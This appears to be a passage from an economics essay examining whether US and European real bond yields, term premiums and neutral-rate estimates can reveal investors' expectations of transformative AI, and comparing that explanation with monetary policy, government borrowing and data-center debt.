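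Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, use four models to estimate from bond prices the average short-term real rate investors expect five to ten years ahead, after removing the term premium. These estimates are available daily, whereas Laubach-Williams estimates can't be updated until new GDP data are released.

### How far apart the estimates are

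The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) compares six measures of the neutral rate. In the last quarter of 2025 they ranged from a little under 1 percent to a little over 3 percent, with an average of 1.43 percent. The median projection from members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US monetary policy, implied a neutral rate of 1.1 percent in March 2026. Continuum Economics' *Taylor Rules for Uncertain Times* uses a Laubach-Williams estimate of 1.7 percent, although the Liberty Street post puts that model's estimate at about 1 percent.

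| Estimate of the US neutral real rate | Period | Percent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression with trends | 2024 | 0.46 | Liberty Street Economics |
| Holston-Laubach-Williams | End of 2025 | A little under 1 | St. Louis Fed |
| Median FOMC member | March 2026 | 1.1 | St. Louis Fed |
| Average of six measures | End of 2025 | 1.43 | St. Louis Fed |
| Laubach-Williams | 2026 | 1.7 | Continuum Economics |
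| Forward rate on inflation-linked bonds, years 11 to 20 | End of 2025 | A little over 3 | St. Louis Fed |

The highest figure is a market rate that still includes a term premium, so part of the gap arises because the methods measure different things. But even with the premium removed, the four models that Christensen and Rudebusch use give estimates that differ by about a percentage point, although all four draw on prices of US inflation-linked bonds.

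Each individual estimate is also uncertain. For the US figure of 0.46 percent, Liberty Street Economics gives a 68 percent interval from about minus 0.5 to above 1, and a 95 percent interval from about minus 1.5 to above 2. These intervals imply a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 0.8 or 0.9 points. A ten percent chance of explosive growth should raise the ten-year yield by 0.7 points. Even if a ten-year yield were the neutral rate plus an effect from AI, an analyst using this method could not tell that rise from an ordinary error in the estimate.

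In August 2026, economists disagreed about whether US monetary policy was loose or tight. The San Francisco Fed (2026) published an estimate of a medium-run neutral rate, which also responds to shocks that fade within a few years. Policy was loose by that measure, according to Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026). The same policy rate of 3.50 to 3.75 percent was perhaps half a point above neutral by the FOMC members' long-run estimates.

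Changes in the neutral rate are easier to estimate than its level, because an error that affects every year equally cancels out. Del Negro and colleagues find that the US neutral rate rose by 1.11 points between 2019 and 2024, with a 95 percent interval from 0.18 to 2.06, which excludes zero but is almost two points wide. Other methods give smaller rises. MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic* reports that the Holston-Laubach-Williams estimate rose by a quarter of a point over the same years, and the Laubach-Williams estimate by half a point. In *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest*, Hartley (2026) finds that survey-based measures rose after the pandemic, while model-based ones were mixed or fell.

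Even a perfect estimate of the neutral rate would not show what rates would be without AI, because the neutral rate can itself reflect expectations about AI. If investors expected explosive growth, they would probably also expect higher short-term rates in five to ten years, and a model based on bond prices would count the increase as part of the neutral rate. Subtracting that estimate from the yield would remove some of the effect the analyst was looking for. The Laubach-Williams method has a weaker form of the same problem. If people spent more because they expected to be richer, output and inflation would hold up at higher interest rates, and the estimated neutral rate would gradually rise. The AI argument needs a baseline that excludes only beliefs about AI, and none of these methods estimates one.

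### What else moves real rates slowly

To estimate what real rates would be without transformative AI, an analyst would have to add up the other forces that act on them over decades, and those forces have been large. Ryser's *US Neutral Rate Likely To Remain Low* reports an estimate by the economist Lukasz Rachel that the neutral rate in advanced economies has fallen from more than 7 percent in the early 1980s to between 0 and 1.2 percent. According to Haver Analytics, the average of Federal Reserve estimates for eleven advanced economies fell to about minus a third of a percent after the 2008 financial crisis and has since recovered to roughly 1.2 percent.

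In *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, Rachel and Smith tried to explain a 4.5 percentage point fall in real rates. They attributed part of it to slower expected growth, but more to changes in saving and investment. Ageing populations and rising inequality increased saving, and emerging economies' precautionary saving contributed to a lesser extent. Firms could buy the same equipment for less money, and governments invested less. Rachel and Smith thought these forces could explain about four of the 4.5 points, but stressed that the uncertainty was "huge". The unexplained half point is about as much as a seven percent chance of explosive growth by 2036 would add to a ten-year yield.

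Demand for safe assets also lowers government bond yields, because investors accept less interest when they expect to be repaid and can always sell the bond. In a version of their model that separates this effect, Del Negro and colleagues attribute 0.85 percentage points of a 3.1-point fall in the US neutral rate between 1990 and 2019 to growing demand for safety and liquidity. They attribute 0.49 points of the rise since 2019 to a partial reversal, with an interval from just below zero to just above one. The central estimate is as large as the effect of a five percent chance of extinction by 2036.

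Public debt, by contrast, raises real rates, because governments that borrow more compete for the same savings, but estimates of the effect vary widely. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a 2009 study by Laubach, which found that long-term real rates rise by about 25 basis points when the projected deficit rises by 1 percent of GDP. They also cite a more recent survey by Gust and Skaperdas, which puts the effect at between 1 and 6 basis points. If investors came to expect deficits larger by 3 percent of GDP, real rates would rise by about 75 basis points on Laubach's estimate and by 3 to 18 on the survey's. Depending on the estimate an analyst uses, government borrowing could therefore account for all of a rise in yields, or for so little that nearly all of it is left for AI to explain.

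Ordinary progress in AI is also one of these forces. Rachel (2025) lists AI with deglobalization and weaker demand for safe assets as something that could raise the neutral rate, although he thinks several such forces would have to act together to return it to its pre-2008 level. In his analysis, AI raises productivity and investment but need not bring growth close to 30 percent. If rates rose because investors expected a good decade for productivity, that would be evidence of their beliefs about AI, but not about transformative AI.

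### Growth and real rates in the data

The AI argument also depends on real rates responding to expected growth. In the survey comparison that gave an average response of 0.53 points, Chow and colleagues measured real rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds for 14 countries. For a larger group, they subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of the government's default risk.

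In countries and years with expected growth one percentage point higher, inflation-linked yields were about 0.6 points higher. In the larger group the difference was only 0.19 points. Chow and colleagues put more trust in regressions on changes, because a constant error in a country's measured rate then drops out. Their coefficients, with the R-squared (the share of the variation in rates that expected growth accounts for), were:

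| What the regression compares | Inflation-linked yields | Ordinary yields minus expected inflation | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.19 and 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.50 and 0.99 | 0.23 and 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 and 0.44 | 0.28 and 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 and 0.63 | 0.82 and 0.89 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

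(Each cell has two coefficients because Chow and colleagues measured growth in both GDP and consumption.)

All the coefficients are positive and nearly all are statistically significant, which is good evidence that real rates and expected growth tend to move together. The R-squared values matter more for setting a baseline. Even at 0.27, knowing expected growth reduces the typical error in predicting a country's real rate by only 15 percent. For changes, where the highest R-squared is 0.10, the reduction is at most 5 percent. At expected growth of 2 percent, the fitted lines give an inflation-linked yield of between minus 0.8 and minus 0.9 percent, almost four points below the simple model. Chow and colleagues warn that their adjustments for default risk make the levels imprecise.

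These are correlations, and something else could be moving both growth forecasts and rates. Chow and colleagues planned to isolate the effect of growth by using announcements of new patents, but that part of their November 2023 draft was unfinished. The abstract of a December 2024 version, reposted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), states that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates.

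Economists who study longer periods mostly disagree. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2019) found no reliable positive link between growth and safe real rates in more than a century of American data. Claudio Borio and co-authors (2022) examined about 150 years and concluded that none of the usual drivers of saving and investment seemed to matter. Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing (2024) went back to the fourteenth century and found no relationship between long-term real rates and growth in output or population. In their data, the global real rate drifts down by about 1.6 basis points a year.

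The two sides measure real rates differently. Inflation-linked bonds are only a few decades old, so anyone studying earlier periods has to estimate what inflation lenders expected. Chow and colleagues criticize Lunsford and West, Borio and co-authors, and Schmelzing's earlier work for doing this with simple forecasts based on past inflation. Their example is September 2023, when American inflation had been 3.7 percent over the previous year and was falling fast. Professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent for the year ahead, so a forecast that simply repeated the past rate would have understated the real interest rate by one percentage point.

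Such errors are probably largest after wars and supply shocks, when growth is also unusual. They may therefore not average out over a long sample, as random errors would, and can hide a true link between growth and real rates or even reverse its sign. Default risk causes a similar problem. Schmelzing's estimates show real rates rising sharply during the Napoleonic wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect that this was because lenders feared default.

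Measurement probably explains part of the disagreement, but the newer data, from inflation-linked bonds, come from a period when growth slowed, populations aged and real rates fell in most rich countries. Because growth and real rates fell together, a regression in levels will produce a positive coefficient even if neither affects the other. Regressions on changes are less exposed to this problem, and growth explains the least in them. It seems likely that expected growth affects real rates, but that other forces usually matter much more.

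### A cross-check on the predicted rise

The regressions provide a rough check on the rise that the Euler equation predicts. A ten percent chance of explosive growth by 2036 raises average expected growth over the decade by 1.4 percentage points. The six regressions on changes in inflation-linked yields have an average coefficient of 0.56. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.8 points in the ten-year real yield, close to the 0.7 from the Euler equation. Using the lowest and highest of the six coefficients instead gives rises of 0.6 and 1.4 points.

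The close match is partly luck. With a curvature of 0.56, as the average coefficient suggests, the Euler equation gives only 0.5 points because, unlike a linear regression, it accounts for the declining value of additional wealth.

The small revisions in the data also differ in kind from a ten percent chance of transformative AI. When a country's expected ten-year growth rises from 2 to 2.3 percent, its outlook improves slightly in most possible futures. A ten percent chance of transformative AI leaves nine futures in ten unchanged and changes the tenth radically. Surveys might not register that chance, because forecasters usually report the growth rate they think most likely, which would still be about 2 percent.

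## Ordinary rate movements, term premiums and liquidity premiums

A ten percent chance of explosive growth by 2036 should add about 0.7 percentage points to the ten-year real yield. The yield on ten-year TIPS moves by about that much in an ordinary year. Even an analyst who knew exactly what real rates would average without transformative AI would have to separate AI's effect from these movements. Part of any yield also compensates investors for risk or for the difficulty of selling the bond, and nobody can observe that part directly.

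### How much real yields move

In Federal Reserve data, the ten-year TIPS yield ranged from a little over 4 percent in early 2000 to about minus 1.2 percent in 2021. The table shows roughly how much it typically changes (the standard deviation) over shorter spans. The last column shows what chance of explosive growth by 2036, compared with no chance, would raise the ten-year yield by the same amount.

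| Span | Typical change in the ten-year TIPS yield | Chance of explosive growth with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 0.05 points | Under 1 percent |
| A month | 0.2 points | 3 percent |
| A year | 0.7 points | 10 percent |
| Two years | Just under 1 point | 14 percent |

Nominal yields have moved somewhat more than real yields over long spans, because expected inflation changes too. In *Estimating the Term Premium* (2026), Zehao Li finds that the typical monthly shock to the ten-year nominal yield was 0.26 points between 1987 and 2020. If each month's change is independent of the last, the typical change grows with the square root of time, reaching 0.9 points over a year and 1.3 over two.

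The ten-year nominal yield fell by 0.23 percentage points in the week to November 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.23 percentage point in week* (2026). About half of the fall came in a single session, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.92%* (2026) notes that daily changes are usually below 10 basis points. Attributing the whole fall to AI would imply that investors had cut their probability of explosive growth by about three percentage points that week.

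Some of this movement is temporary, and averaging reduces it. Li splits the nominal yield into a trend and a temporary part. The temporary part is typically about 0.36 points above or below zero. Roughly a quarter of any deviation disappears each month, so half is gone in ten weeks and nearly all in a year. Averaging twelve monthly readings cuts the typical error from 0.36 points to about 0.23, and averaging two years of readings cuts it to about 0.18. If the readings were independent, twelve would cut it to 0.10, but part of each month's deviation carries over into the next.

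Averaging doesn't remove movements in the trend. Li finds that yields are so persistent that statistical tests can hardly distinguish them from a random walk, in which the best forecast of next month's yield is this month's. For example, the ten-year nominal yield rose from 1.73 percent on March 4, 2022 to 3.48 percent on June 14, according to Liberty Street Economics, and it has not returned to 1.73 percent since.

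If investors came to see a ten percent chance of transformative AI and kept that view for years, yields would rise and stay up, just as they would after a lasting fall in saving or rise in government borrowing. Averaging yields over time removes temporary movements, which are the easiest to distinguish from such an effect of AI, but leaves the lasting ones. Investors' beliefs are also more likely to change over a longer averaging period.

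### Expected short rates and the term premium

Economists split a ten-year bond's yield into the average short-term rate that investors expect over the decade and the term premium:

ten-year yield = expected average short rate + term premium

The term premium mainly compensates investors for the risk that rates will rise after they have locked in a yield. It can be negative if investors value long bonds as insurance. Liberty Street Economics (2014) reports that the New York Fed's estimate was sometimes negative in the 1960s. If the premium moved for reasons unrelated to AI, an analyst could try to subtract it from yields and look for beliefs about AI in the remainder.

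The two best-known models for doing this come from Adrian, Crump and Moench at the New York Fed and from Kim and Wright at the Federal Reserve Board. Both condense the yields on bonds of many maturities into a few factors, such as the general level of yields and the gap between long and short ones. They estimate from past data how those factors change over time, then use the results to forecast the short-term rate over the next ten years. The average of these forecasts is the expected short rate, and the yield minus this average is the term premium.

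The weak step in estimating the term premium is forecasting short rates, because the estimate depends on how quickly they are assumed to return to their long-run average. Suppose the short rate is two percentage points above that average. If half of the gap closes every 1.4 years, the expected short rate over the next ten years averages 0.4 points above the long-run average. If half closes every seven years, it averages about 1.3 points above. If the ten-year yield has risen by 1.3 points, the estimated term premium therefore rises by 0.9 points under the first assumption and not at all under the second.

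Past data do little to settle which speed is right, because American yields have gone through only one full cycle in sixty years, rising from 1961 to 1981 and then falling until 2020. Adrian, Crump and Moench rely on yields alone, while Kim and Wright add surveys of professional forecasters' expectations for short-term rates in six months, in a year and on average 6 to 11 years ahead.

Li, Meldrum and Rodriguez (2017), in *Robustness of long-maturity term premium estimates*, tested why the two models differ. When they added the surveys to the New York Fed's model, its estimates became very similar to Kim and Wright's. Without surveys, forecasts of short rates return to their average too quickly, so expected short rates move too little and the term premium moves too much.

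Surveys bring a different problem, because forecasters and bond traders may have different expectations. Li and colleagues also note that a survey average weights every respondent equally, whereas the market price depends on the investor who is just willing to buy or sell. If bond traders took transformative AI seriously and most forecasters didn't, a model that relied on surveys would attribute the effect of the traders' belief on yields to the term premium instead of expected short rates.

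### How far the estimates disagree

The Dallas Fed article *Term funding premium*, by Ramaswamy, Searls and colleagues, reports that the New York Fed's estimate of the ten-year premium was about 0.6 points in June 2026. The Korea Daily's *US Long-Term Treasury Yields Surge* (2026) reported that by early October the premium had risen about 0.4 points in two weeks to close to 1 point, its highest in 12 years. RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) gives 0.96 points for October 9 and 0.75 for a week later. A six percent chance of explosive growth would also add about 0.4 points to the yield, but investors would be unlikely to form such a belief in two weeks and half abandon it in the third.

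Kim and Wright's estimate was 0.65 points on April 24, 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Term Premium on a 10 Year Zero Coupon Bond*. A third model, by Christensen and Rudebusch, puts the ten-year premium much higher, at 1.31 points on November 19, 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums*. Its late-October estimate was 1.30 points, about half a point above RSM's mid-October figure.

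The gap between the models' estimates changes over time, so it does not cancel out of comparisons between dates. In McBride's *Lawler* (2026), a newsletter post, the housing economist Tom Lawler compared all three models' estimates for the end of 2025 and October 16, 2026. Ten-year yields rose by roughly 0.9 points between those dates. Higher expected short rates account for almost all of the rise in both the New York Fed's model and Christensen and Rudebusch's, while the term premium accounts for slightly less than half of it in Kim and Wright's. The estimates therefore differ by about 0.4 points for a single year's rise.

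Over longer periods, the published estimates tend to move in the same direction. Li and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between monthly changes in the New York Fed's estimate and in Kim and Wright's, so changes in one account for about half of the variation in the other. Sometimes one estimate of the premium was positive while the other was negative.

Each estimate is also uncertain on its own. The Federal Reserve's *Three-Factor Nominal Term Structure Model*, the Board's guide to Kim and Wright's estimates, warns that models that don't use surveys tend to have "very wide confidence intervals". One reason is that nobody knows what level short rates will eventually return to. In *When Long-Run Trends Are Unknown*, a model of how investors learn about that level, the confidence band around the long-run real rate is as much as 3.4 percentage points wide.

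Zehao Li shows how much estimates of expected short rates depend on the period the data cover. He estimated one standard model, of the type the New York Fed uses, on several periods and compared the results for dates that the periods shared. The estimate of the short rate that investors in September 1981 expected five to ten years ahead differed by as much as 4.6 percentage points, depending on whether the data began in 1961 or 1981. When the model uses data from 1961 onwards, lower expected short rates explain 87 percent of the fall in ten-year yields around Federal Reserve announcements between 1990 and 2020. When it uses data from 1990 onwards, they explain only 14 percent.

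As a remedy, Li proposes a model that lets the long-run level of rates drift. Its estimates depend much less on the sample, and in them expected short rates account for over 90 percent of the same fall. That is an improvement, but stable estimates can still be wrong. Li and colleagues make the same point about using surveys, which also makes estimates more stable.

### Real term premiums and liquidity premiums

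All of these estimates are for nominal bonds. Part of a nominal term premium compensates investors for the risk of unexpected inflation, which buyers of inflation-linked bonds don't bear. D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2014) built a model that separates the parts, and Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, updated it. It splits the two kinds of yield as follows:

nominal yield = expected real short rate + real term premium + expected inflation + inflation risk premium

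TIPS yield = expected real short rate + real term premium + liquidity premium

Subtracting a nominal term premium from a TIPS yield would be a mistake because it would remove an inflation risk premium that the yield doesn't contain. The real part of the term premium can still be large. Kim and Wright (2005) found that about two-thirds of the fall in nominal term premiums after mid-2004 came from real term premiums, but there is no reason to expect that fraction to hold in other periods.

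D'Amico and colleagues estimate the liquidity premium in TIPS, which are harder to trade than ordinary Treasury bonds, by comparing TIPS yields with the real yield consistent with nominal yields, inflation and forecasters' expectations. TIPS usually yield more, and the excess is the liquidity premium. In the model, this premium depends partly on the factors that drive all yields and partly on a factor that affects only TIPS.

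In calm markets, the premium is usually a few tenths of a percentage point or less. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that it was as high as 1 point when the US government first issued TIPS and investors were unfamiliar with them, and 3.5 points during the 2008 financial crisis (3 points in another version of the paper). The premium on index-linked gilts, Britain's inflation-linked government bonds, reached nearly 2.5 points.

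A premium of 3.5 percentage points raises a ten-year yield as much as a 30 percent chance of extinction within the decade, or a 44 percent chance of explosive growth. Between September and November 2008, the ten-year TIPS yield rose from about 1.9 percent to about 2.9 percent, while the nominal yield fell slightly. Collapsing growth expectations should have lowered real rates, but investors sold TIPS to buy ordinary Treasuries, which they could resell more quickly.

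Correcting for the premium helps, but the correction is itself an estimate. The two versions of the 2008 peak differ by half a point, about as much as a seven percent chance of explosive growth would add to a ten-year yield. The premium is also measured only relative to nominal Treasuries, and Durham finds in *Nominal U.S. Treasuries Embed Liquidity Premiums, Too* that those bonds carry liquidity premiums as well. If so, the corrected TIPS yield still includes whatever premium nominal bonds carry.

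Investors also seem to want extra yield just for tying up their money. Ramaswamy and colleagues infer this from Treasury notes whose interest payments rise and fall with short-term rates. These notes carry almost no interest-rate risk, yet they have consistently paid more than a series of short-term bills. Investors can use swap contracts to turn a ten-year Treasury into a similar floating-rate investment, which in June 2026 paid about 0.4 points above the overnight rate, compared with an estimated total term premium of about 0.6 points. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this extra yield a term funding premium and find that it depends mainly on how many Treasuries bond dealers are holding, which has little to do with anyone's view of 2036.

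### The sell-offs of 2013 and 2022

In May 2013 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that the Fed might soon slow its bond purchases. The ten-year TIPS yield rose from an average of about minus 0.65 percent in April to about 0.65 percent in September. The nominal yield rose less, from about 1.75 to 2.8 percent, and the Fed kept short-term rates near zero throughout. An 18 percent chance of explosive growth within ten years would have raised the real yield by the same amount.

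According to Liberty Street Economics (2017), the New York Fed's model attributes nearly all of the 2013 sell-off to the term premium. Models that include surveys generally find smaller movements in the premium, so the exact share is uncertain. The ten-year TIPS yield ended 2013 at about 0.8 percent and was at roughly half a percent or higher at the end of each of the next three years. Changes in the term premium can last for years, and even averaged over 2014 and 2015, the yield was more than a percentage point above its April 2013 level.

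The British crisis of 2022 was faster and easier to recognize. On September 23 the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the thirty-year nominal gilt yield rose by more than a point in three trading days. Many pension funds had borrowed to buy more long gilts. As gilt prices fell, the funds had to provide more collateral, and they sold gilts to raise it, which pushed prices down further. On September 28 the Bank of England began buying long gilts, and the thirty-year yield fell by about a point that day.

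Index-linked gilts sold off again in October. Their thirty-year yield rose by more than 0.6 percentage points on October 10 alone, and the Bank of England began buying them too the next day. If explosive growth had a steady chance of about 1 percent a year, the thirty-year real yield should be 0.93 percentage points higher. Forced selling raised it by about two-thirds of that amount in a day.

Ramaswamy and colleagues find that the term funding premium on ten-year gilts jumped in September 2022 and fell back after the Bank of England stepped in. A similar jump occurred in the United States in March 2020. An analyst could use this measure to identify and exclude such episodes. It would have been less useful in 2013, when the rise in yields was slower and lasted much longer.

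### When the premium contains part of the signal

Subtracting the term premium from the yield makes sense only if beliefs about AI don't affect the premium, but they do in the simple model that predicts a 0.7-point rise in the ten-year yield. In that model, short-term real rates jump to 31 percent when the AI arrives, so a ten percent chance of explosive growth raises the average expected short rate by 1.4 points, as much as it raises expected growth. The term premium is the yield minus the average expected short rate, so it falls by about 0.7 points.

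The premium falls because scenarios with very high interest rates contribute little to a bond's price. The Federal Reserve's guide calls this effect the convexity premium and says it is usually fairly small. It becomes large when there is a small chance of rates many times higher than normal.

A model's estimate of the term premium would probably move in the opposite direction. American data since 1961 include no real rates near 31 percent, and forecasters who report the most likely path would leave out an event with a ten percent chance. Long yields would rise while short rates and forecasts hardly changed, much as in 2013, so most of the rise would show up in the model as a higher term premium. An analyst who then subtracted the estimated premium would see almost no effect from AI, although AI had caused the entire rise.

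Extinction risk raises short-term real rates immediately, so expected short-term rates and the ten-year yield rise together and the true term premium hardly changes. But the central bank might not let short-term rates rise, in which case the models would have the same difficulty.

AI could also change how risky long bonds are. If good news about AI raised share prices and lowered bond prices, bonds would gain value when disappointing AI news lowered share prices. Investors would accept a lower term premium in return for that insurance. If news about AI mainly made extinction seem more likely, shares and bonds could fall together, and investors would want a higher term premium. Andrews and Farboodi mention another possibility, from work by Kung and co-authors, in which AI progress improves the government's expected finances, making its bonds safer.

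Leaving the premium in also causes a problem, because AI can raise it even if nobody expects transformative AI. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers, and The Korea Daily reports that some buyers of their bonds sell Treasury futures to hedge against interest rate changes. The research organization AMRO found that large technology companies' bond announcements raised ten-year Treasury yields by nearly 4 basis points, according to Newsroom America.

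## The rise in real rates since 2022

Data-center borrowing is only one of several explanations for the large rise in real yields. The ten-year TIPS yield averaged minus 0.99 percent in December 2021 and was 2.95 percent on December 3, 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). A ten percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 should add at most 1.05 percentage points, and only about 0.3 if the AI raises growth to 10 percent instead of 30. The actual rise of 3.9 points is between four and twelve times as large as these estimates.

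Many things besides expectations about AI moved yields. If those expectations explained the whole rise, investors who ruled out transformative AI in 2021 would now have to see a 49 percent chance of explosive growth within ten years, or a 33 percent chance of extinction. The rise is large enough to include the effect of a ten percent chance of transformative AI, but other causes could also account for all of it.

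### When yields rose

The table's monthly averages come from two St. Louis Fed series, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. The last thirty-year figure is a mid-month value from Robertson (2026), *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*.

| Month | Ten-year real yield (percent) | Thirty-year real yield (percent) |
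|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | -0.99 | -0.42 |
| December 2022 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| October 2023 | 2.41 | 2.48 |
| September 2024 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| December 2024 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
| May 2026 | 2.04 | 2.73 |
| August 2026 | 2.40 | About 3 |

(Single days can differ from these averages. The thirty-year yield ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, for example.)

The ten-year real yield rose in two stages. It gained 3.4 percentage points between December 2021 and October 2023, then drifted down for more than two years. It was 2.06 percent in July 2025, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, and fell to 1.72 percent on February 27, 2026, according to *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). It has since risen by 1.2 points, and the St. Louis Fed average for September was already 2.64 percent.

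Most of the initial rise came too early for AI to be a likely cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by then the ten-year yield had risen by about 2.5 of the 3.9 points. The remaining 1.4 points are more than a ten percent chance of extinction could add, and match the effect of a 20 percent chance of explosive growth.

The ten-year yield was about the same in August 2026 as in October 2023, but the thirty-year yield was half a percentage point higher. This implies that the forward rate for years 11 to 30 rose from roughly 2.5 to 3.3 percent. A new belief that transformative AI might arrive by 2036 should instead have raised the ten-year yield more than the thirty-year yield, and about twice as much if investors saw no risk after 2036.

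This does not rule out such a belief, because the Federal Reserve was cutting short-term rates for part of the period. The cuts would have pulled the ten-year yield down more than the thirty-year yield, so something else must have offset that effect. It could equally have been AI or any other force that raises long-term rates.

Yields can also rise without anyone changing their mind about AI. A ten-year bond bought in December 2021 matures at the end of 2031, while one bought now matures at the end of 2036. Suppose investors have believed since 2021 that transformative AI has a ten percent chance of arriving between 2032 and 2036, spread evenly over those years, and no chance of arriving sooner. That belief would have added nothing to the ten-year yield in 2021, but in the growth case it would add almost half a percentage point today.

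Yields have risen in Europe too. In mid-August, Robertson reports, British and German ten-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade. Ten-year nominal yields on November 27 were 5.20 percent in Britain and 3.28 percent in Germany, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026). If investors expect both central banks to meet their 2 percent inflation targets, real yields are about 3.2 percent in Britain and 1.3 percent in Germany. (Index-linked gilts yield less than that calculation implies, because their payments follow a price index that usually rises faster than the one the Bank of England targets.)

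A belief in transformative AI should raise rates everywhere, since neither extinction nor explosive growth would be confined to one country. But inflation, higher policy rates and heavy government borrowing have also affected many countries at once. One fund manager told Robertson that defense, energy security and infrastructure mattered more for European yields than AI spending did.

### Central banks

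Tighter monetary policy best explains the first sharp rise. In late 2021 the Federal Reserve was still holding its policy rate near zero and buying bonds, which kept yields low. Between March 2022 and July 2023 it raised the rate by 5.25 percentage points to bring inflation down.

The effect of that increase on the ten-year yield depends on how quickly investors expect short rates to return to their long-run average. If they expect half of the gap to close every 1.4 years, an increase of 5.25 points raises the average expected short rate over ten years by about 1.1 points. If they expect half to close every seven years, the average rises by 3.3 points. Both speeds are plausible, so monetary policy could account for anything from a third to nearly all of the 3.4-point rise in the ten-year real yield up to October 2023.

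Central banks probably also contributed to the rise in 2026. The war with Iran began in late February, just as real yields reached their low for the year. Oil prices rose, and investors began to expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates (Ma, *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*, 2026). American consumer prices were 4.1 percent higher in October than a year earlier. In early December the two-year nominal yield was 4.86 percent (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), more than a percentage point above the policy rate in August. PIMCO's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* attributes the rise since late February far more to changing expectations about monetary policy than to any AI-related increase in the term premium.

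Even so, policy can't be the whole explanation. The ten-year real yield is now half a percentage point higher than in October 2023, although the policy rate was above 5 percent then and only 3.50 to 3.75 percent in August 2026. In *Q&A on the Global Bond Market Sell-Off*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) points out that thirty-year yields rose in August even as investors came to expect easier policy from the Federal Reserve, which should have lowered long yields if expected policy were driving them.

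### Government borrowing

Brooks, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks investors want extra yield because American public debt is growing out of control. Ma reports that the federal deficit widened from $1.78 trillion in fiscal year 2025 to $1.99 trillion in 2026, adding to a debt of about $40 trillion. Net interest payments came to $1.05 trillion, or 3.2 percent of GDP, a record.

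In August, *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks 2026) compared this borrowing with companies' borrowing. A country's current account balance equals the combined net saving of its households, companies, financial firms and government, so a deficit can be traced to the sectors that are borrowing. During the technology boom around 2000, American nonfinancial companies switched from net saving to net borrowing, and for a few years they accounted for the entire current account deficit. In the first quarter of 2026, by contrast, those companies were net savers and the government was borrowing.

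This is good evidence that government borrowing is the larger drain on savings, but weaker evidence about what changed. Companies that now save much less than they used to also push rates up, even though they remain net savers. The figures also stop in March, early in the 2026 rise. The government borrowed even more in 2020 and 2021, when real yields were near their lowest, though the Federal Reserve was buying much of the debt.

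The increase in the deficit, about 0.6 percent of GDP, also looks too small to explain the second burst. If investors expected it to be permanent, Laubach's estimate implies a rise of about 0.16 percentage points in long-term real rates, and the newer survey by Gust and Skaperdas implies less than 0.04. Brooks could reply that a risk premium need not grow in step with the deficit, because investors might tolerate rising debt for years and then lose confidence quickly.

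If investors have lost confidence, they do not seem to expect the government to inflate the debt away. Lange gives a nominal ten-year yield of 5.08 percent on December 3, only 2.1 points above the real yield. That gap is roughly the average inflation investors expect over the decade, and it is low for a country where prices rose 4.1 percent in the past year. Fear of inflation would mainly raise nominal yields, so the fiscal explanation for real yields must involve competition for savings or fear of default.

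### Data centers and faster growth

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has blamed AI companies for a sell-off in government bonds. Patterson and Mallaby discuss the accusation in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations. Brooks suspects that the explanation is popular in Washington because it distracts from the deficit.

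Some evidence supports the idea that borrowing for AI is raising bond yields. By mid-August, according to Robertson, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. An investment adviser writing in Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* says the effect might be recent because technology companies paid for about $2 trillion of AI investment since 2023 from their own cash flow, and are only now turning to the bond market for an estimated $5 trillion of spending by 2030.

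Spending cash also affects interest rates. A company that pays for a data center out of its profits can't put that money into Treasury bills or return it to shareholders, who might have lent it. Bond sales therefore understate how much AI investment adds to the demand for savings. But even $220 billion in seven and a half months is less than a fifth of what the government borrows over the same time.

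The borrowing may affect yields on technology companies' bonds more than Treasury yields. PIMCO finds that AI's influence is concentrated in the spreads on these companies' long bonds, meaning the extra yield the bonds pay over Treasuries. Investors who had to absorb a large volume of Meta bonds, for example, would want a higher yield on those bonds before they wanted one on Treasuries.

The most optimistic explanation is that investors expect the economy to grow faster. Roubini's *Where Will the Global Bond Rout Hit Growth and Equities* attributes the rise in American yields largely to higher potential growth from technology investment, stronger private demand for credit and the end of the stagnation that followed 2008. At least part of this is probably true, given how much companies are spending on AI.

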